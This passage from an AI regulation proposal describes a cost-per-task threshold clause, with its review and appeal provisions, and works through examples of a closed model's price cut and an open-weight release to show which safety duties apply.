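9. **Review.** The agency reviews the tasks, price sources and the factor of four every six months, and publishes its reasons for any change.
10. **Appeal.** A developer may appeal within 30 days. An independent panel repeats the disputed runs and decides within 60 days. A closed model may stay on sale during the appeal, but an open-weight release waits.

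This clause would accompany a training threshold, so that the agency knows which developers to expect. Without a filter like this, the agency would have to test every model before release, including thousands that have no chance of completing the tasks.

### The clause and a price cut

A closed model completes one of the listed tasks for $240 per success, of which $20 is tool fees. It is above the line. Its cost on standard hardware is $35, so the developer already has to protect the weights. The developer then cuts its token prices by 80%, as OpenAI did with Luna. The new cost is:

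$220 × 0.2 + $20 = $64

The agency can apply the new prices to the itemised record without repeating any runs, and tell the developer before the price cut takes effect that the remaining duties will apply. If the developer limits the cut to batch requests, the agency has to check whether the task can be done with batch requests. If the cut is a one-week promotion, the clause covers the model for about three months, which is severe but discourages discounts timed to fall between measurements.

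The clause gives the developer a reason to stop cutting its price when the task costs $101. Ordinary customers would then pay more, and the gain in safety over $99 would be negligible. Any single line creates this incentive. A legislature can weaken it by imposing only light duties just below the line, such as a report and a round of testing, and reserving expensive ones for models far below it.

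### The clause and a new open-weight release

Another developer plans to publish a model's weights. No host sells it yet, so with no market price to use, the agency runs a compressed version on rented hardware. The agency finds a cost of $300 per success, with a range of $220 to $410. Dividing by four gives $75, with a range of $55 to about $103. Part of the range is below $100, so the clause covers the model. Before publishing, the developer has to test the model with its safeguards removed.

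The developer appeals, and further runs narrow the range to between $280 and $330. After the division, the range is $70 to $83, and the model is still covered. If the developer had kept the same model closed and sold the work for $300, the clause would have imposed only the security duty, and only if the cost on standard hardware was below $100.

With a factor of two, the original range would have been $110 to $205 and the developer could have published without further duties. The factor therefore matters as much as the dollar line, but the agency has much weaker evidence for it. It can improve that evidence by measuring the same weights again after one and two years, including the best modified versions it can find. The agency should raise the factor for later releases if costs typically fall tenfold, and lower it if they fall by half, because the current factor would then be delaying developers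 unnecessarily.

The clause is hard to enforce against a developer abroad who publishes weights without asking. The agency could still test the weights the day they appear and impose duties on domestic hosts, which can monitor their customers even though the developer can't. The rule still wouldn't cover people who run the model on their own machines.
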